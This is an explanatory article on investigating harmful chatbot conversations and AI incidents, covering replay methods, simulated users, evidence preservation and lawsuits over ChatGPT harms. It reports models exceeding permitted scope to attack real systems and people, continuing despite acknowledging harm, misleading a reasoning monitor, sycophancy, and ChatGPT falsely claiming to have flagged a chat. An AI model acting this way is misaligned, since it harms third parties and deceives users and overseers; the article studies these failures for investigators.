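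The control for position makes this weaker evidence that romance keeps people talking. Halfway through, a chat of 1,000 messages has 500 left and a chat of 400 has 200 left. At any given relative position, the number of messages left is proportional to the chat's total length, so the regression mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. The chatbot's affection may have kept the user there, or a user who was already attached may have both written romantic messages and stayed longer. The researchers allowed for repeated messages from the same participant when they calculated the uncertainty, but that doesn't remove lasting differences between participants. They describe their results as correlations.

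Mehta and colleagues tried to get closer to cause with a test of Granger causality, which checks whether one party's past messages improve predictions of the other's next message beyond what the other's own past messages can do. They fitted one statistical model in which a user's delusional messages could depend on the chatbot's earlier ones, and another without that link. The model with the link fitted much better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters). On average, earlier delusional messages from the chatbot were associated with nearly 50% higher odds of a delusional message from the user.

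The result counts against the view that chatbots merely echoed delusions, but an unrecorded cause could still explain it. For example, the user may have been losing sleep, and the chatbot may have responded to that before the user wrote anything delusional. The labelling may also have contributed to the result, because a delusional chatbot message could affect how the model labelled the user's reply. A controlled experiment would give better evidence, but Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in people would be unethical, so researchers experiment on simulated users instead.

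### Building a simulated user

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes a typical design for simulating a user. The software draws a persona at random from lists of ages, jobs, places, problems, emotions and speaking styles. One language model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a pension, and a second writes a short description of each remaining persona. A third plays that person in conversation with a chatbot, and a fourth checks the latest turns for a natural ending, such as a goodbye.

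A simulated user can start to talk like the chatbot, which is called echoing. This happens partly because of how the software presents the conversation history to the language model, which normally writes the assistant's turns but here has to write the user's. *SPASM* stores who wrote each message and labels it for each model as its own or its partner's. Human reviewers found no echoing with this method, which also reduced drift in the persona's stated concerns and emotions.

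To replay a real case, the tester should base the persona only on messages the person wrote before the edited turn. A persona written from the whole transcript would include the letter, and the simulated user might then bring up the authorities regardless of what the model said.

### How closely simulators resemble people

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) lists several ways to check a simulator against people: comparing overall statistics (such as message length or how often the user succeeds), rating single messages for naturalness, or comparing whole conversations. It also provides data for testing whether a simulator can predict a user's next message. An investigator could run the same test on turns before the edit, where the person's real replies exist, but after the edit there are no real replies to compare with.

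The largest comparison here comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators that faced the same agent. For each kind of behaviour, such as expressing frustration, they calculated

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

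If people expressed frustration in 30% of messages and the simulator in 10%, the match would be 100 × 2 × 10 / 40, or 50. The overall score averages four groups of such behaviours with two other measures, one comparing the agent's success rates and the other comparing users' ratings of the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

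*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a further sign of the same problem. The measured performance of assistants fell significantly when researchers trained a simulator to write more realistic messages. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants.

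None of these comparisons used harmful conversations, where an over-cooperative simulator could make a replay exaggerate how much harm a sober reply could have prevented. A real person who is convinced of a theory may argue with the sober reply or open a new chat to get one they prefer, while a simulated user may just accept it. The scores of Zhou and colleagues also compare groups, so a simulator could match the average customer perfectly and still poorly imitate the one person whose conversation is under investigation.

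### Simulated people drift too

In long replays, the simulated user may also drift out of character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four language models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judges who had not seen the persona rated the student's symptoms in those turns from 0 to 54.

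Without any correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of that decline may have been natural, since a real student might also mention fewer difficulties as the conversation went on, and the study had no real students for comparison. Corrections reduced the decline: the final score was 13.2 when the full persona was repeated three times, and 18.9 with the best method, which compared the simulated student's recent behaviour with the first rating and wrote a specific instruction.

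If a simulated user starts out convinced of the theory but gradually becomes calm and reasonable without the chatbot's help, fewer letters will appear whether A3 is edited or left unchanged. A placebo replay is therefore essential, although it can't recover the effect the edit would have had on the real person.

Correcting the drift can also erase some of the changes the tester wants to measure. The methods Leins and colleagues tested return the persona to its starting point, which makes sense for a student whose ADHD should stay constant. But in a delusional conversation, the tester wants to see how the chatbot changes the user, and it can't persuade the simulated user of anything if the software keeps restoring the original persona. A reasonable compromise is to restore stable traits, such as the person's way of writing, and let their beliefs change.

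### Matching the personas

A matched-persona experiment puts the same simulated person into conversations with different chatbots or different instructions. Because each persona appears under every condition, its starting beliefs can't explain differences between the conditions. The reverse experiment measures how much the user contributes by changing the persona and keeping the chatbot the same.

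Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented a small study of this kind at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, titled *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine invented personas each had three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot received regular prompts to stay grounded in reality. In another, it received a safety instruction once at the start, and in the third it received neither. Two GPT models then rated each conversation from −1 to 4 on how far it confirmed unsupported beliefs.

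Regular grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). To test significance, the researchers tried all 512 combinations of signs for the nine differences. Only four gave an average difference at least this large in either direction (p = 0.0078). Regular grounding and the single instruction differed by only 0.03 points, but nine personas are too few to show that they work equally well.

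Liu and colleagues removed the interventions from the transcripts before the judges saw them, but the chatbot's style still revealed some of them. A simple classifier identified the condition from the remaining text in 55.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have been reacting to style. The researchers call the study a pilot and make no claim about clinical benefit.

The scores also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which turn went wrong. A tester could adapt the design by giving the grounding prompt at only one turn and changing that turn across copies of the same persona. The result would still combine the model's direct response with the simulated user's reaction to it. The *SPASM* conversations suggest that this reaction can be large. The same persona's messages were very similar across conversations with some chatbots but varied widely with others.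 However, a language model played these users, and a person may be more or less easily influenced.

### What a transcript can't show about the person

Even a perfect account of who influenced whose messages would not show what happened to the person. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people may write nearly the same thing while one is agitated and fixed in their belief and the other is calm and open to doubt. Risk also can't be read directly from the words. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while other patients express strange and disorganised thoughts but pose no danger to anyone.

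The first delusional message therefore shows when the person first wrote the idea in that chat. By then they may have believed it for weeks, or they may still have been playing with it. Likewise, if these messages stop, the person may have recovered or may have stopped telling the chatbot.

Information beyond the text of a conversation can help separate the user's influence from the model's. ChatGPT's export format includes the time of each message, which a PDF copy lacks, and messages throughout the night would suggest lost sleep. Interviews can add what the person was thinking and doing. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who said they had been through such an episode. But hindsight may change how people remember the beginning.

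Morrin and colleagues would rather collect evidence at the time. After a short conversation, researchers could ask people how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue the conversation, then track their sleep and behaviour. For suspected cases, clinicians could ask patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link these to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

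In a single case, a dated message from the user to someone else may help more than any analysis of the chat. Suppose the user in the invented conversation had texted their sister the day before A3 to say that the theory would change history. The belief would then be older than A3, the reply that called the theory revolutionary, although A3 could still have strengthened it. If the user had instead texted that the theory was probably nonsense, they would more likely have come to believe in it later.

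## Investigating an incident

A text to the user's sister helps only if someone collects it before the phone is replaced. An investigation should therefore start by gathering evidence and leave replays until later:

1. Preserve the transcript and everything else the model received with it.
2. Define the outcome.
3. Screen the whole transcript, including stretches that look harmless.
4. Write down rival explanations and what each one predicts.
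5. Test those predictions by replay, with a placebo.
6. Report the result, its uncertainty and the explanations that remain open.

The order matters because an investigator who defines the outcome after seeing the replays can pick whichever definition gives the clearest answer.

Suppose the investigator of the invented conversation wants to know why A3 called the theory revolutionary. Four explanations call for four different tests:

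| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The compliment in A2 led to stronger praise | Replace A2 with a neutral reply and redraw A3 |
| The software had dropped the sober explanation in A1 | Put A1 back and redraw A3 |
| The company had switched to a new model version | Redraw A3 with both versions |
| The model happened to pick an unlikely reply | Redraw A3 unchanged and count how often the claim recurs |

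In the resampling example, 40 of 100 new versions of A3 repeated the claim, so the recorded reply wasn't unusual. The other tests need records that may no longer exist.

### What to preserve

| Record | Why it matters | In a ChatGPT user's own export? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Another version may behave differently | Often a model name, but not the exact version |
| System prompt | It shapes every reply | No |
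| Memory from other chats | It may have introduced the idea under investigation | Not as the model received it at each turn |
| Sampling settings | They change how often a rare reply appears | No |
| Tool results, and summaries of older turns | The model may have relied on them | Incomplete |
| Safety-filter scores | They show whether the company's systems noticed anything | No |
| Edits and alternative replies | The person may have read a reply that is not on the final branch | Usually, unless the user deleted the chat |

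Summaries are easy to overlook. In one of the security incidents that Anthropic investigated in September 2026, the software twice replaced the older part of the record with a summary. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never answered yes just before the second summary, but did about 40% of the time just after it. Someone reading the full transcript would find this change puzzling, because they can still see text that the model no longer had.

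Huo and colleagues list four things to record at every step an agent takes: the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action the software carried out, and the result. They say that reproducing a failure requires at least a log of the random elements, but that current testing tools barely support such logging. They add that raw agent logs have no common format.

Chat records also need to be preserved quickly. OpenAI says it erases a chat from its servers within 30 days after the user deletes it, with some exceptions. Users should export their data before they delete anything, and the investigator should ask the company to keep its own copy. The investigator should leave the original file untouched, record its hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and work on a duplicate.

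A hash can't show that a file was genuine when it was hashed. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined in that case were spoofs. (METR tests AI systems and investigates incidents independently of their developers.) The best way to check that a chat is genuine is to compare the user's export with the company's copy.

### Screening the whole record

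In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. AI agents had done much of the searching, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed those runs only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Four known cases are a small test, however, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

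A company could use the same two stages to look for other users who had conversations like the invented one. The first stage would be much harder to design, since no simple marker like a web address indicates a delusion.

A model's reasoning can also mislead the judge that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. It would be sensible to run such a judge twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions. In a chat, the second run could leave out the passages where the model argues for the user's theory.

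### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. According to Fortune (2025), his conversation with ChatGPT ran to a million words over 300 hours. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

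Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, contacted Brooks, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* recounts that Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released that March to study emotional use of chatbots. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique.

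These figures are good evidence that the conversation was sycophantic and that an existing tool could have detected it. They do not help much in finding where it went wrong, because they are rates for a sample and do not show which turn was flagged first. Even a label for every message might not help much. If ChatGPT had agreed this readily from the start, and each reply had an independent 85% chance of being flagged, there would be a 98% chance of at least one flag in the first two replies.

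Investigators also need to compare these rates with those in ordinary chats with the same model. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but it too had no comparison group. A label that applies to nearly everything a model writes can't explain why only some conversations end badly.

When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT that he needed to report what had happened. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. A reader of the transcript could suspect that ChatGPT had no way of doing this, but only OpenAI could confirm it, as it did to Adler. The transcript also couldn't show whether OpenAI's own automatic checks had flagged anything.

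Gemini's answer may have been more sober because Gemini was a different model or because it had not written the previous three weeks of replies. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give Gemini the full history and give GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, a fresh start. Finding the pivotal turn would still require resampling with GPT-4o.

### Judging what a model believed

A developer can do much more to investigate incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in security exercises, where a model had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them access, and they broke into real systems.

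In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. The company now thinks the models read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on their written reasoning.

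The September investigation used four kinds of evidence. The first was again the chain of thought, this time compared with fresh copies' readings of the same tool results. The copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, saw each result without the rest of the transcript and labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to say whether each result pointed to a real system, while the original model did not address the question for 27% of them. But the original model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so its silence on the others explains only part of the difference.

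The second method was to interrupt the transcript and ask the model questions. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. That share later fell to nearly zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown. When the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world effects rose from 13% to 27%.

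The third method was to look for signs of doubt in the model's activations. One tool, which describes activations in words, indicated "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The fourth was edited replay, which Anthropic used extensively. If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have changed its actions. When such evidence was added at one point in the transcript, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated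 way to carry it out in 22% of them.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the replays deserve more weight in deciding what caused the behaviour, because they directly tested the July explanation, which rested on the chain of thought. But the earlier part of the transcript already contained the model's plan, so the model may just have continued it in the replays.

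There is some evidence that a reminder affects a model less as more turns follow it. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action. A warning in a long chat may lose its effect in the same way, but nobody has run this test on a harmful conversation.

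Replays of another incident show why the effect of inserted text should be compared with that of neutral text. The model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of unedited replays. When the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of replays, so adding a sentence may have had some effect regardless of what it said.

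Sometimes the best repair is to change the instructions rather than any of the model's turns. When the investigators told this model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less severe cases, such as submitting a form on a real website or getting around a restriction on data. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. An investigator can test this by replaying the task with rewritten instructions and comparing the results with replays that use the original ones.

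### A second investigation

The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work. They added to this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then either continued for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results, or answered direct questions about the target.

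After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models the researchers tested also often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

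An investigator who asks a chatbot why it gave harmful advice therefore shouldn't expect to learn the reason. The chatbot may correctly answer that the theory is worthless and still draft the letter when the conversation resumes.

A growing problem for replays is that a model may recognise one and behave differently than it would in a real conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it too often suspected a simulation. In their separate test with 100 invented scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Where the model's reasoning is available, the tester should count the replays in which it mentions a test or a simulated user, and report results with and without them.

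Both investigations found that Mythos 5 reasoned its way towards continuing the task. The investigations aren't fully independent, because the two teams shared and discussed their findings. Both also concern agents that attacked real people or companies, which is plainly a bad outcome, whereas in a delusional conversation people can disagree even about whether the outcome was bad.

The final report on a chat should separate what the record shows from what the replays estimate. For the invented conversation, it might state that A6 contains the letter, that keeping A3 raised the chance of a letter by 45 percentage points (give or take 12) in replays with a simulated user, and that nobody knows whether the company changed the model before A3. It should not imply that someone could have caught A3 at the time, because a turn that later explains a failure may have been hard to spot as it happened.

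### Access and privacy

Outside investigators depend on what the developer lets them see. For its own incidents, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. At OpenAI, three investigators worked on site for a total of six days, according to METR's report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Other developers and investigators should include the same statement, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a redaction matters.

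A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts from the British incident, and a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted text. The same arrangement would suit a harmful chat, where names and places may matter to the analysis but few people need to see them.

Futurism reports that Adler had Brooks's permission to use his transcript. But a long personal chat also describes relatives, friends and colleagues who haven't given permission. The Human Line Project removed identifiers from the logs it supplied for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* before the researchers saw them. Each person should have the same placeholder throughout. If "my sister" and her name are replaced with different placeholders, a reader may not notice that the user stopped mentioning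 her.

Each replay sends the conversation to a model again, so if an outsider uses a hosted model, its provider receives the user's messages, possibly thousands of times. The user's consent should cover this, and the investigator should check how long the provider keeps the data. Courts can also order companies to hand over records. A developer can run replays on its own systems, but then the outsider has to trust the developer's set-up or work inside it.

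### Reporting duties

As of December 2026, the EU, California and New York all have relevant laws, but none requires a company to identify the turn that caused the harm.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. These include incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so some delusional episodes could qualify. A provider needs some idea of the cause to propose a useful correction, but the Act doesn't prescribe how to find it.

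California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. One person's delusion would ordinarily not qualify. A separate California law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports give totals without personal information, so they can't show what happened in any one conversation.

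New York's RAISE Act will give frontier developers 72 hours to report safety incidents once it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's law on AI companions, which is already in force, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts but does not require incident reports.

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter is not a law, but it addresses conversations like Brooks's more directly than the two frontier laws do. The attorneys general also asked for independent audits, procedures for reporting incidents, and direct notice to users who had received such outputs. To send those notices, a company would have to find the harmful messages in its users' chats. It could do that with labels like Adler's, without working out which turn was pivotal.

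## Transcript evidence in lawsuits over chatbot harm

A company can notify users about harmful messages without knowing whether anyone was hurt, but an injured person who sues for damages generally has to prove that the company sold a defective product or acted carelessly, and that this caused the injury. Allan Brooks, whose transcript Adler analysed, is now suing OpenAI. A high rate of sycophantic replies will not prove his case by itself.

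### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the cases below are in California, where plaintiffs rely mainly on strict product liability and negligence. Strict product liability requires them to show that the product's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, but not that the company was careless. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Negligence requires them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

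Both theories require causation. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. California courts usually ask instead whether the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. The two tests normally give the same result, but they differ when either of two causes would have been enough alone. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, but both can be substantial factors.

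An intervening cause is a later event that helps cause the harm, such as a decision by the user. It frees the company from liability only if the court finds it so unforeseeable or extraordinary that it supersedes the company's earlier conduct.

| Legal question | Closest measurement | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Was the design defective? | Replay with a safer design | It can't weigh the product's benefits against its risks |
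| Was the company careless? | Safety-filter scores and test results | They don't show what a reasonable company would have done |
| But-for cause | Edited replay with a placebo | It measures the model's output, not the injury |
| Substantial factor | Editing all the suspect turns together | No percentage separates "trivial" from "substantial" |
| Intervening cause | Continuations with a simulated user | The simulator can't show why the real person acted |
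| Was the harm foreseeable? | Labels from annotators who don't know the ending | The general risk may have been foreseeable before the chat began |
| How is fault shared? | None | Fault depends on how unreasonable each party's conduct was |

### From 85% to 40%

In the resampling example, redrawing A3 lowered the chance of the letter from 85% to 40%. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. In cases about toxic substances, some US courts have asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk, because more than half of the cases among exposed people would then be due to the exposure. The same calculation for the letter gives

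(0.85 − 0.40) / 0.85 = 0.53

So at least 53% of the letters that follow the recorded A3 would not have appeared after a redrawn A3. The share could be as high as 71%, because the redrawn replies might also cause some letters, which would partly hide how many they prevent. But with 100 continuations on each side, the 95% interval for the 53% runs from about 39% to 63%, so these replays don't clearly pass the test even for the letter.

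The letter is also only something the model wrote. Suppose the user sent it and lost their job, and that someone in this position would lose their job 50% of the time with the letter and 30% without it, since they might contact the authorities anyway. If A3 affected the job only through the letter, redrawing A3 would lower the chance of losing the job from 47% to 38%. The share of job losses that the redraw would certainly have prevented falls to 19%. Replays can't supply the 50% and 30% figures. For those, a court would have to rely on witnesses and on medical or employment records, which rarely produce a number.

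Redrawing A3 may also be the wrong comparison. The law compares what happened with what would have happened without the defect or carelessness. If the model called nearly every theory revolutionary, redrawing A3 would change almost nothing, even though that habit might be the defect the plaintiff alleges. Replacing A3 with a sober reply is closer to the legal comparison, and replaying the whole conversation without the alleged defect is closer still.

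### Claims that need no faulty turn

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven cases asked California's courts to handle their suits together with an eighth. In their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they challenge the design of ChatGPT as a whole. They allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability, a push towards longer conversations and a memory that stored intimate details. They also allege inadequate safety testing and a failure to warn. To support these claims, a transcript has to show how the features affected the user over time, but it doesn't have to contain one decisive message.

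A replay could test such a claim by switching off the chatbot's memory or using another model throughout. In *DelusionEval*, some models wrote far fewer delusional replies than others to the same conversation prefixes, which suggests that safer behaviour is possible. A plaintiff would still need to show that safer behaviour was feasible when the conversation took place.

The plaintiffs in one of these cases, Shamblin v. OpenAI, allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Investigators could examine that allegation by comparing replies from before and after the upgrade, ideally by replaying the same conversation prefixes with both versions.

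Some medical cases depend more on a particular message. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. Lawyers can look for that schedule in the transcript, then ask whether she followed it and whether doing so caused her death.

A plaintiff may not need to separate the effects of the model's turns. If A2 and A3 both contributed to the letter, the tester can replace them together, because the same company's chatbot wrote both. The exact turn matters if something changed between them, such as the model version or what the company knew.

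States can also sue companies for deceiving consumers. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that the company used sycophancy to manipulate users and build dependency. In a deception case, a state usually has to show that the company misled consumers, not that one reply injured a particular person, so transcripts can serve as examples of how the product behaved.

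### What the courts have decided so far

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Seven more suits followed that November, including those of Brooks and the Shamblin family. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases involve deaths, and that the people who died were aged 16 to 48.

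The San Francisco court granted coordination in February 2026 and included four later cases. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had injured anyone.

One of the added cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case is about her killing and the federal case is about his suicide.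 In April 2026, the federal judge refused to pause the federal case, partly because the state case might not resolve all the issues in it. Both cases involve the same chat history, but a turn that mattered for one death may not have mattered for the other.

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Annotators who read the chat without knowing about the shooting could help test whether his plans were foreseeable. Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn is a legal question that no one can answer by analyzing the transcript.

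Two other rulings went somewhat further, but neither decided causation. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such a temporary order can prevent further harm before anyone has proved what caused the earlier harm.

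### Selective quotation

In the Raine case, the two sides describe the same log differently. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. OpenAI accused the parents of quoting selectively and filed the transcripts under seal.

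All of these counts could be correct. A reply that gives a crisis line's number may also mention suicide, so both sides can count the same message. The total number of referrals doesn't show whether they stopped as the conversations grew more dangerous, or whether a harmful answer followed them.

Long logs make selective quotation easy. In a log of 20,000 messages, 1% is 200, enough to fill a complaint with alarming replies or a defence with responsible ones. US courts have a rule of completeness that lets one side introduce the rest of a document if fairness requires it, but few jurors will read 20,000 messages. The two sides could agree on a random sample and a codebook that covers helpful and harmful replies, then plot both kinds over time.

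### Dividing the fault

California reduces a plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user and the rest to the company, the company would pay $700,000. Jurors consider how unreasonable each party's conduct was as well as how much it contributed to the harm, so neither a replay percentage nor a Shapley value determines how fault is legally divided.

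A transcript can show that a user ignored warnings or disguised a request as fiction, but not how far the user's illness or age excuses this. The chatbot may also have influenced the conduct the company blames the user for. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault.

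### Who has to hand over the logs

The company usually has the most complete record, and a plaintiff can demand relevant parts of it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In the coordinated cases, the San Francisco Superior Court suspended new discovery motions until a coordination judge took over, but the parties still had to discuss unresolved disputes over evidence with each other.

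Access is harder when the user has died. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide Soelberg's full chat history. Soelberg had posted videos of his chats online, but he chose what to post. Adams was not the account holder, so her estate can't rely on a user's right to their own data.

Many US states let an executor obtain the contents of a dead person's electronic communications if that person had consented or a court orders it. Legislators wrote these laws with email and stored files in mind, and a chatbot conversation isn't clearly either.

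Other users' logs could also provide the comparison group that studies of harmful chats have lacked. In a copyright case, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade users' privacy. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A court in an injury case might decide differently, since conversations about mental health are especially sensitive.

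### Getting an analysis into evidence

The transcript should be easier to admit than an analysis of it. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A plaintiff who offers A3 wants to prove only that the chatbot called the theory revolutionary, not that the theory is revolutionary.

The other side can still dispute that the transcript is genuine. Federal rulemakers have a working draft, Rule 901(c), that would require the party disputing it to show some evidence of AI fabrication before the court looked into it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the rulemakers' adviser has proposed a list of facts that could count as such evidence. One is that a party offers only something made from the original file and not the file itself, so a plaintiff with screenshots should also produce the export.

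In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. Federal judges also consider whether researchers have tested and reviewed the method, what its known error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. California's state courts exclude speculative expert opinion and require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. Resampling a harmful chat might not meet that requirement, because researchers have barely tried it.

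Rule 702 already covers an expert who uses AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a gap where the witness is not an expert, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing this gap by treating AI statements as hearsay. The proposed Rule 707 would instead apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence.

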